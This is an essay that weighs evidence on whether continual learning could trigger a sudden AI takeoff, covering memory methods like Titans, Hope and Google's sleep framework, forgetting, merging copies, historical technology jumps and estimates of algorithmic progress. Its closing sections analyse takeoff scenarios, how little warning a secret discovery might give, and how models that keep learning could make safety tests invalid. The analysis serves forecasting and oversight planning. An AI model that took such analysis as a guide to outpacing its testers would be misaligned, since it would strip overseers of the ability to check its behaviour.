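The most relevant test for a takeoff is whether AI systems get better at AI research with experience. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave five leading models series of three to five related machine-learning problems, such as forecasting traffic or finding the equation behind noisy measurements. The models had 30 minutes for each problem. In one condition, the model kept its session and files from one problem to the next, and in the other it started afresh each time.

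A quarter of the way through the allotted time, the models with experience led by an average of 24.0 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline, their lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 did clearly better with experience, by 7.6 points, while Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored highest without experience, did slightly worse with it.

Experience mostly helped the models get started. Kimi K3, for instance, reached its first working solution 9.2 minutes sooner with experience. When Qin and colleagues corrected for the earlier start and the better first solution, none of the five models improved its solution faster with experience than without.

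In one series about energy forecasting, they also tried passing on lessons only as written cards. For two of the four models they reported on, cards from an unrelated series improved the final results about as much as cards from the same series. The models may therefore have benefited more from general advice about running experiments than from specific discoveries.

These results weaken the idea that adding memory to today's models would quickly make them much better researchers. But the series were very short, and most comparisons rest on a single pair of runs. On the artificial problems, the early advantage was usually larger on later problems than on the first, so experience may add up over hundreds of problems. Half an hour is also too short to develop the judgement that human researchers build up over years.

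*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) uses longer assignments from 89 professional roles. Each of its 120 tasks has five levels, and a system must pass each level to unlock the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and completed all five in 23.3% of tasks, even with feedback and a second attempt after each failure.

These scores understate how often the system passes the levels it reaches, because one failure locks all the remaining levels. A system with a constant 75% chance of passing each level it reached would complete all five about 24% of the time and pass about 46% of all levels, which is almost exactly what happened. The results therefore don't show that the system gets better as it goes, though later levels may be harder, which could hide an improvement.

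### A network that changes as the model reads

To keep a lesson in notes, a model has to put it into words. *Titans + MIRAS* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, 2025) presents Titans as a way for models to update their memory while running. Titans stores the lesson in the weights of a small extra network instead, while the main model's weights stay fixed.

The memory network learns to produce the right value for each key, much as attention matches keys with values. Surprising text produces a large error and changes the network's weights more, while text the network already predicts well barely changes them. The weights also decay a little at every step, so the network gradually forgets what it no longer encounters.

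In the simplest possible version, the memory is a single number *m*, and it predicts a value *v* by multiplying a key *k* by *m*. Each time it reads a pair, it updates *m* to

$$m_{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,m-2\theta\,(mk-v)\,k$$

where θ sets how fast it learns and α how fast it forgets. Suppose the key 1 stands for "first position in a list", and *m* starts at 0 because most languages count from 0. The model then reads Tarn code in which the value is 5. With θ at 0.1 and α at 0.01, *m* rises to 1 after one example and 1.79 after two. If the examples continue, it settles at about 4.76, because forgetting keeps pulling it back. If they stop, the rule slowly fades.

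The real network stores many associations at once, and its updates have momentum, so one surprise can keep affecting the weights for several steps. To use the memory, the model turns its current input into a query and adds the network's output to the context as a few extra tokens.

The main advantage of the memory network is that it stays the same size however much the model reads, whereas an ordinary model's stored keys and values grow with every token. The fixed size also limits how much the network can hold, so it has to compress and lose detail. Updating it takes extra computation, because the system has to calculate weight changes while answering.

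According to the essay on the continual learning overhang, a Titans model fine-tuned for the test was over 90% accurate at combining facts scattered through a million tokens. The largest model in the experiments had 760 million weights and trained on 30 billion tokens, both tiny by current standards. Finding facts in a long text is also much easier than learning a profession.

### Catastrophic forgetting

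Changing a model's weights can damage what they already store. Transformer explains that researchers call this catastrophic forgetting because the loss is sudden and complete. Researchers first described it in small networks in 1989, and there is some evidence that it is worse in larger language models.

Training a network on a new skill can erase an old one because the network uses the same weights for many skills. Suppose a network has two weights, both set to 2, and an old skill works as long as they add up to 4. A new skill requires the first weight to be 5. Training on the new skill alone changes only the first weight, giving 5 and 2. The sum is now 7, so the old skill is lost. Weights of 5 and −1 would have allowed both skills, but training on the new examples did not change the second weight.

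IBM groups the remedies into three families. Replay mixes old examples into the new training, which in this case would lead the network to 5 and −1. It works well, but someone has to keep the old data and pay to train on it again. Regularisation slows changes to the weights that matter most for old skills, which also makes it harder to learn new ones. Expansion adds new weights for new skills, so the network keeps growing.

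Google's Hope model is designed to reduce forgetting by updating different parts of the network at different rates. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) presents the theory behind it. In an ordinary language model, attention responds to every token, while the weights never change after training. Hope adds a chain of blocks that update at rates between these two extremes. One block might update every thousand tokens and the next every ten thousand. Fast blocks pick up new material quickly but also lose it quickly, while slow ones keep what they have for longer.

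The clearest test of this design uses two languages that the models hadn't learned in pretraining. The models learned Manchu and then Kalamang from material in their context, and had to translate phrases from both into English. With ordinary in-context learning, they did much worse than when they learned either language alone, and largely went back to translating as they had before seeing any material. Versions of Hope with more levels of memory retained more, and the version with three levels nearly matched its results from learning each language separately. Ordinary fine-tuning did worse than in-context learning on at least one of the two languages.

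This is evidence that a model can keep what it learned from one body of text while learning from another. But the sequence included only two languages, and since models learn Kalamang mostly from example sentences, the memory may have stored phrases rather than an understanding of the language.

The experiments were again small. The largest Hope model trained from scratch had 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion tokens of training data. In other tests, the researchers took an existing Llama model with 8 billion weights, replaced some of its fixed parts with Hope's blocks and trained it on another 15 billion tokens. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, said Google's results didn't resolve the problem of forgetting, although they suggested that updating at several speeds could reduce it.

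### Why personal weights are expensive

If a model's weights change as it works, copies that work for different users end up with different weights. The provider can then no longer serve those users with one shared set of weights, an arrangement that keeps AI services affordable.

To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from its memory. This often takes longer than the arithmetic, so companies answer many users at once. Suppose a model takes up 100 gigabytes and 200 people are using it. The chips read the weights once and produce one token for each person. If each person had their own version of the model, the chips would have to read 200 sets of weights to produce the same 200 tokens. The company would also have to store 20,000 gigabytes instead of 100. With 80 gigabytes of memory per chip, that would take 250 chips instead of two.

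Smaller changes take less storage. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the main weights fixed and trains only a small add-on. If each add-on were a hundredth of the model's size, all 200 would take up 200 gigabytes. Transformer compares them to sticky notes in a cookbook, which are fine for a few changes but can't turn the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual. Titans is closer to LoRA than Hope is, because only its memory network differs between users, while almost all of Hope's weights can differ.

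The essay on the overhang expects the first commercial uses to avoid the problem. A developer could update a model on recent news overnight and give everyone the same new version, or a large company could pay for a private version that has learned its code and internal documents. Giving each user separate weights also makes safety testing harder. Goodhart points out that a model that keeps learning could behave differently for different users, so a test of one version is weaker evidence about the others.

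### Moving the context into the main weights

The most direct way to keep what a model learns in context is to train it on what it has just read. Test-time training does this while the model is still working on the task, adjusting its weights to better predict the incoming text. NVIDIA presents TTT-E2E, a version tested on models with 3 billion weights, as the first to show "a sign of life" on keeping both error and delay low as contexts grow. But TTT-E2E is designed to handle one long text. Test-time training gives a model long-term memory only if the system saves the changed weights for later sessions.

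Self-distillation uses the fact that models often reason better about material in their context than about material they have been fine-tuned on. Two copies of the same model get the same question, but only one of them, the teacher, also has the relevant document. Training then adjusts the other copy, the student, until it gives the same answers without the document. If *p* is the probability the teacher gives to each possible next token and *q* the probability the student gives it, training reduces

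$$\sum_{\text{tokens}} p\,\log\frac{p}{q}$$

Suppose a Tarn program fetches the first item of a list. The teacher, which has the manual, gives 5 a probability of 90% and 0 a probability of 10%, while the student gives them 1% and 99%. The sum is about 3.8, and it falls to zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. In many versions, the student writes its own attempts and the teacher scores them token by token, so training corrects the mistakes the student actually makes.

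Google's sleep framework builds on this idea. Google Research announced it in October 2026 in *The sleep framework*, and *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. While awake, the model takes in new text and its fast blocks change. During sleep, it receives nothing new and goes through two stages.

The memory consolidation stage moves knowledge from a fast block to a slower one. Before the fast block's next update, the system adds a small set of new weights to the slower block. The teacher is the model before the update, and the student is the model with the fast block updated and the new weights added. Training changes only the new weights until the student behaves like the teacher. Leaving the slower block's existing weights unchanged protects what they already store. Behrouz and colleagues found that copying the teacher's probabilities wasn't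 enough, so they also reward the student for continuing the teacher's texts as the teacher did.

In the other stage, called dreaming, the model writes practice texts about what it has recently learned. The system also uses a randomly chosen part of the network in this stage, to encourage unexpected connections between subjects. It then trains a separate copy of the model on each of the most promising texts and rewards the model for those that improve the copy's performance.

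One experiment tested how well the model, after training, could answer questions about encyclopaedia passages it could no longer see. SEAL, in the table below, is an earlier method that also has a model write its own training texts.

| Method | After 1 passage | After 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the passages | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
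| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| Full sleep, four memory levels | 48.9% | 46.2% |

Sleep did best, but it beat SEAL by only two to three percentage points, and most of the benefit came from the practice texts. The model still got more than half of the questions wrong, although the passages contain the answers. A model with the passage in context would presumably get most of them right, so a lot of the information in the passages still isn't stored in the weights.

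Sleep also improved mathematical reasoning a little. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, went from 73.8% to 79.2% on a 2024 math competition, compared with 76.6% for plain self-distillation and 75.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. It still reached 78.2% when the researchers removed the weights that sleep had added, so those weights contributed only about one point. On a set of abstract puzzles, sleep succeeded 80% of the time and SEAL 72.5%, but there were only eight test puzzles, and the researchers had excluded those that standard methods couldn't solve.

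All this takes more computing resources than saving a note, because the system has to generate practice texts, train copies on them and run reinforcement learning, and the slower blocks gain weights over time. These experiments also don't show how the method would behave after hundreds of rounds of sleep, when small losses could add up.

Transformer reports that the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted in late 2025 that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. The public evidence from 2026 falls short of that. According to Turing Post, a survey from that year found that current methods work only in limited settings. According to the overhang essay, from the first half of 2026, no frontier model could learn through its weights after release, and the leading models in *Continual Learning Exam* that autumn still had frozen weights. Snorkel AI's benchmark included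 no method that changes weights, so it doesn't show whether such methods would beat notes at the same tasks.

### Merging what many copies learned

Memory could make a single copy of a model better at its job, but the takeoff scenario that Patel described to Sutskever also requires one model to gain the skills of thousands of copies that each learned a different job. There is much less evidence for this step than for memory in a single copy.

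The easiest method is to pool the notes. But if 10,000 copies each wrote 1,000 tokens of notes on each of ten tasks a day, they would produce 100 million tokens daily, a hundred times what fits in a context window of a million tokens. The model would have to retrieve a small selection, and Cheng and colleagues found that lessons from one kind of task can hurt performance on another. They solved this by keeping the lessons for each task family separate. That gives each copy access to the right notes, but it doesn't combine the experience of a chemist, a lawyer and an engineer in one model, which is what would make the merged model superhuman.

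Pooled notes can also contradict each other. If one company's database stores prices in cents and another's stores them in dollars, the note "prices are in cents" would be correct only for the copy working with the first database. Every note therefore has to include where it applies.

Merging weights is harder, because two copies can store the same skill differently. Suppose a skill works when the product of two weights is 6. One copy might learn it as 1 × 6 and another as 6 × 1. Averaging the weights gives 3.5 × 3.5, or 12.25, and the skill is lost. Copies that start from the same model and change only a little are less likely to diverge like this, but they have presumably also learned less worth merging.

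*Agent-Dice* (2026) combines separate updates more carefully, strengthening what they have in common. It reports good results on models that operate software and use tools. This approach suits lessons that many copies learned independently. But a takeoff would depend at least as much on discoveries made by only one copy, and a method that favours agreement might weaken those.

Teaching a single student model avoids the need to match up weights. Behrouz and colleagues define their method so that one larger model can learn from several small ones, but their main experiments use only one teacher, the model's own earlier state. In the experiment with eight teachers and one student, all the teachers received the same text. These experiments don't show what happens when a thousand teachers have each learned something different.

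Developers could also skip the merging and train the next model on records of what all the copies did. This already works on a modest scale for Cursor's model. But changing weights takes a lot of data, as Patel argued, so the next model might learn almost nothing from something that one copy worked out once. Scenario B may therefore need part of the breakthrough in scenario A.

Qin and colleagues leave learning across many agents to future work, and say it would be hard to measure because what each agent learns depends on how it interacts with the others. A useful test would give a hundred copies a hundred unfamiliar jobs, merge what they learned into one model, and compare that model with each specialised copy on that copy's job. The test should also include problems that require knowledge from several jobs at once, because a model that passed only the first part would be a convenient replacement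 for the hundred specialists but would have no abilities they lacked.

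## Whether the improvement would arrive all at once

A better way of learning could raise AI capabilities in one step or in many. The history of other technologies and the shorter history of AI give a rough idea of how common large steps are.

### How often technologies jump

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarises a study of 38 technological trends, such as the size of ships and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. For each new record, the researchers extended the earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential curve and worked out how many years of ordinary progress the record represented. They called a jump of at least ten years a discontinuity and a jump of more than 100 years a large one. They counted a discontinuity as robust only if it was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

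Ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph and nuclear weapons, produced large, robust jumps. Another 53 produced smaller or less certain ones. The average trend had a large, robust jump about once in a thousand years, but these jumps accounted for about 14% of all progress.

Those two figures suggest very different odds for AI. A rate of 0.1% a year implies a chance of about 1% in a decade. But a takeoff would involve a great deal of progress in a short time, so the share of progress, about one in seven, is probably the better guide. Both figures are likely to be too high for a typical technology, because AI Impacts (2015) chose trends that it thought might contain jumps. It describes its results as a "loose upper bound".

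Jumps were much more common in the features of products than in measures of how well products did their main job. Features, such as the size of a ship, had an average of 4.6 jumps per trend, while the six trends that tracked performance had only two between them, neither of them large. Nuclear weapons, for example, brought a jump of about 7,000 years' worth of progress in energy per kilogram of explosive, but not clearly a jump in explosive power per dollar. The amount of text a model needs is also a feature, so it could jump without a similar jump in what AI systems can do.

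Steady progress can also have a sudden effect. Aeroplanes got faster year by year, but they couldn't compete with ships across the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When they did so in 1919, the record speed for a crossing rose by as much as it would have in 351 years at the old rate. A data-efficient learner could improve just as steadily in small experiments while it was still too expensive for a full-size training run. Once it became affordable, its effect on the best AI systems would come all at once, although anyone following the experiments could have predicted it.

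The study looked at two trends in AI, the strength of chess programs and the accuracy of image recognition, and found no jump of more than ten years' progress in either. But that threshold is too high for a field that moves this fast. A two-year jump could matter enormously, and the study wouldn't have counted it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores on many benchmarks into a single number. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. The best score has recently been rising by 14 points a year, so a ten-year jump would be 140 points, almost four times the difference between those two models.

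Software may also be more prone to jumps than ships or bridges. Grace (2015) pointed out that a single insight can greatly improve a program, and that nobody has to build a factory to use that insight.

### A few large discoveries

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines which discoveries reduced the computation needed to train language models. An earlier study had estimated that models needed 22,000 times less computation in 2023 than in 2012 to reach the same performance. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the best-known improvements, then extrapolated the differences to the scale of 2023 models. They could account for about a 3,360-fold gain. Because the individual gains multiply, the table compares them by the number of doublings each contributed.

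| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the doublings |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs, an older network design, to transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other improvements they included | 2.6 times | 12% |

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress has been more punctuated than smooth, with long periods of small refinements between rare changes of design. That supports the expectation of a sudden jump. But the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation used, from about 8 times at a low level of performance to 29 times at a higher one and roughly 77 times at the scale of training in 2017. Developers therefore got the full benefit gradually, as their training runs grew.

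If nobody had found the transformer until 2023, when the computers for much larger runs already existed, the whole 352-fold gain would have been available immediately. At a normal improvement of threefold a year, that is more than five years of algorithmic progress. The jump would have been smaller than this because researchers would have kept improving LSTMs in the meantime. Still, a discovery whose benefit grows with scale causes a bigger jump the later it comes, and very large computers already exist for any new learning method found today.

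These numbers are uncertain because the largest model in the scaling experiments had only 29 million weights. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes a total gain of 6,930 times, twice the current figure, from an earlier version of the study. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test better training data, which Patel and Han consider the larger source of recent progress. Their study covers nothing after 2023.

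### Reasoning models as a precedent

The closest precedent for a new learning method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It produced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024, and its competitors soon followed. The table gives some release dates and scores from Epoch AI.

| Model | Company | Release | Months after o1-preview | ECI |
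|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 0 | 135.8 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 3.2 | 142.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 4.3 | 139.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 5.4 | 141.8 |
| Magistral Small | Mistral AI | 10 June 2025 | 8.9 | 134.2 |

DeepSeek released a model that scored higher than o1-preview little more than four months after o1-preview came out. The full time from discovery to imitation was longer, because OpenAI had worked on the method before that release, but we don't know for how long.

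Capabilities jumped, but not by much. The best model in June 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 130.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and o1 reached 142.7 six months later. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts the earlier trend at about 8 points a year, which would have added four points in that time. The other 8.7 points equal about 1.1 years of progress at that rate. At the 6 points a year that Epoch AI gives for models without reasoning, the gain beyond the trend would equal about 1.6 years of progress.

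The improvement looked much larger in subjects where answers can be checked. *Reasoning models beginning with OpenAI’s o1 and DeepSeek’s R1 transformed the industry* reports that an early reasoning model did as well as a human at the 62nd percentile on competitive programming problems, while GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, was at the 11th.

Progress then stayed fast, with the best score rising in a nearly straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year. A jump followed by faster progress is common in the history of technology. Grace found 15 trends whose rate of progress had changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, jumped in 1987 and then rose 14 times as fast as before.

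It is unclear how much of the acceleration came from RLVR. Epoch AI's best estimate for when the ECI sped up is April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out. *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, and two independent straight lines fit those measures best. But the size of an ECI point depends on the assumptions behind the scale, which is why *General capability* compares the ECI to IQ. A straight line on such a scale doesn't prove that abilities grew steadily.

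RLVR therefore provides some evidence for both sides. This major new training method delivered between one and two years of progress at once, rather than ten. But it was an addition to pretraining and worked best on tasks a program can check, so a method that improved learning in every subject might have a larger effect.

### A hundredfold gain, measured in years

In Greenblatt's hypothetical fast takeoff, a late discovery lets developers scale up by a factor of 100. If effective compute normally grows by a factor *g* each year, the number of years of progress in such a gain is

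$$\text{years}=\frac{\ln 100}{\ln g}$$

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, which Ho co-wrote, gives an older estimate that algorithms improve nearly threefold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a newer estimate of about sixfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a high-end estimate, based on how quickly the computation needed to match an existing level of performance falls. The last column of the table assumes that developers also increase their computation fivefold each year.

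| Yearly gain from algorithms | Years of algorithmic progress | Years of combined progress |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| 6 times | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 0.8 |

The combined figures are the better measure of a jump in capabilities, because the earlier trend also benefited from growing computation. At 14 ECI points a year, 1.4 to 1.7 years of progress is about 19 to 24 points. For comparison, o1 and Claude Fable 5 came out 18 months apart and differ by about 20 points. A gain that large in a few weeks would be a shock, but whether it caused a takeoff would depend on how close AI systems already were to doing research on their own.

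Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* provides a rough check. It estimates that early reasoning models did as well on three science and mathematics benchmarks as ordinary models would have with about ten times as much pretraining computation. A tenfold gain is worth half as many years as a hundredfold one, so it equals 1.3 to 2.1 years of algorithmic progress under the first two estimates. The jump in the ECI was similar in size.

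All of this depends on estimates that disagree widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the source of the sixfold figure, stresses that its estimate has a wide range. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* doubts that training efficiency has been improving exponentially and argues that changes such as RLVR can't really be expressed as efficiency gains. If ordinary algorithmic progress is slower than these estimates, a hundredfold gain would be a bigger jump.

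A method that needs 100 times less text wouldn't necessarily be a hundredfold gain of this kind. Suppose a new method learns as much from one token as the old one learned from *m* tokens, but uses *k* times as much computation on each token. As long as developers have plenty of text, its gain in effective compute is

$$\frac{m}{k}$$

If the method needs 100 times less text but 5 times as much computation per token, it reduces total computation by a factor of 20. If it needs 100 times as much computation per token, the total stays the same, and if it needs 1,000 times as much, the total is ten times higher. Most public experiments on learning from scarce text use a lot of computation per token.

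### From discovery to deployment

A discovery has to pass through several stages before it affects the world, and each takes time.

Researchers would try the method on small models first, which can take days to months. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an improvement whose benefit grows with scale may look modest in these tests, and that some methods might even make small models worse while helping large ones. A company could then abandon such a method or take years to recognise its value. GPT-3 appeared in 2020, three years after researchers introduced the transformer.

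If the small tests went well, the company would have to do a large training run, which takes weeks or months and uses chips that other projects need. Developers of reasoning models could save time because they started from pretrained models. OpenAI released o1 three months after o1-preview and o3 four months after that. A method that replaced pretraining would require training a model from scratch, so its first full-size run would probably take longer.

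The company would next test and release the model. It could use the model for its own research before the public heard of it, so the model might affect AI progress before it affects the economy.

Competitors would then try to copy the learning method. They matched o1-preview in about four months, but a secret method might be harder to copy. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that a leading company may keep its innovations from spreading, for instance when they depend on private data or on its own combination of models and hardware.

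Automated research would shorten some of these stages more than others. Suppose small tests take three months, a large run takes four, and testing and release take two, for a total of nine months. If AI systems made the small tests ten times faster, the total would fall only to 6.3 months. The company would need more chips or a method that uses less computation to shorten the large run.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) present a model in which AI progress keeps accelerating without extra people or computers if each additional ECI point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They calculate from speed-ups reported by AI engineers that each point has added about 9% to research productivity since coding agents appeared, though the figure has been rising. They call the calculation rough and list shortages of computation, data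 and human judgement that could weaken the effect.

If their figure of 9% per point held over 19 to 24 points, a sudden hundredfold gain in effective compute would make AI research five to eight times as productive. Progress would speed up a great deal at first, but below the 15% threshold it would then slow down again unless companies kept adding people or computers.

Reports by the AI companies are hard to rely on here. METR (2026) reviewed the part of a February Anthropic risk report on automated research and concluded that the evidence didn't adequately support Anthropic's case, because the staff survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and earlier studies had shown that people judge such things badly. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked that research could speed up substantially before AI systems fully automated it.

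METR may have found such a speed-up more recently. Globaia, a website that summarises METR's work, reports that in November 2026 METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled in speed. It also reports that METR said the public had to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. The estimate should be treated with caution because this account is second-hand. If the estimate is right, and if other companies sped up as much, a hundredfold gain would be worth only about eight to ten months of progress at the new rate. The gain would be just as large, but it would stand out less. It would also stand out less under Davidson's order of events, because an efficient learner produced by automated research would arrive when progress was already very fast.

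### Predictions so far

Greenblatt made one of the earliest predictions that we can now check. In 2023 he accepted that reinforcement learning on a model's reasoning might be important, but said that weak versions already existed and he expected continued progress without a massive leap. Reasoning models arrived the next year. A jump of one to two years is closer to his expectation than to a sudden takeoff, although he didn't predict that progress would stay so much faster afterwards.

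Predictions about continual learning have been less accurate. According to Transformer, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas expected a satisfying solution in 2026, but none has appeared in public. A company may have a better method in private, and his prediction could be considered right if good notes and long contexts count as a satisfying solution.

Patel wrote in June 2025 that nobody would solve the problem within the next few years, and so far he has been right. Amodei estimated in February 2026 that it would take a year or two, which can't be proved wrong until early 2028. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has said that the field is "three or four or five" big papers away from a solution, but he gave no date, so his claim is hard to disprove.

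The question is difficult partly because nobody has agreed on what would count as a solution. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that a system would have to gather its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was facing and absorb the new material without losing the old. He thought Google's Nested Learning probably just made a model forget a little less. Douglas was clearly wrong by Liu's standard, which would be a good one for judging future claims.

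### What to watch for

The three positions predict different things, and outsiders could observe some of them.

| Observation | Position it would favour |
|---|---|
| The best ECI score rises 30 points within three months, nearly two years ahead of the current trend | Sudden jump |
| A new design does poorly in small tests, but its error falls much faster than a transformer's as the amount of text grows | Sudden jump |
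| One company pulls far ahead, and competitors still can't match it after a year | Sudden jump |
| Full-size models gain from a series of methods that each make text go two to five times further | Gradual improvement |
| Systems with memory improve a little each year at learning from experience | Gradual improvement |
| Each ECI point adds more than 15% to research productivity, while models still need hundreds of experts to learn a skill | Efficient learning comes late |
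| AI systems keep speeding up research even after its methods have moved beyond their training data | Efficient learning comes late |

The second observation could give the earliest warning of a jump. Gundlach and colleagues could see the transformer's steeper curve in models with fewer than 30 million weights, which a university can afford to train. But the warning would come only if somebody published the new design and researchers compared how quickly the errors fall instead of picking whichever model did best in the test. A steep curve in small models also doesn't guarantee the advantage will last at full scale.

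The amount of warning differs greatly between the three positions. If the hundredfold gain came through ordinary progress, it would take 1.4 to 1.7 years, and the public could try steadily better models along the way. If it came from one secret discovery, the warning would last from the first convincing small test to the end of the large run, probably a matter of months, and only the company's staff would know. If efficient learning came late, the acceleration of AI research would be the warning, but outsiders would need reliable measurements from inside the companies to notice it in time.

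Continual learning would also complicate safety testing. Transformer quotes the computer scientist Yejin Choi as saying that if models keep learning after release, earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore". Capabilities could then rise without a new release to signal the change, and testers would have to keep examining systems already in use.
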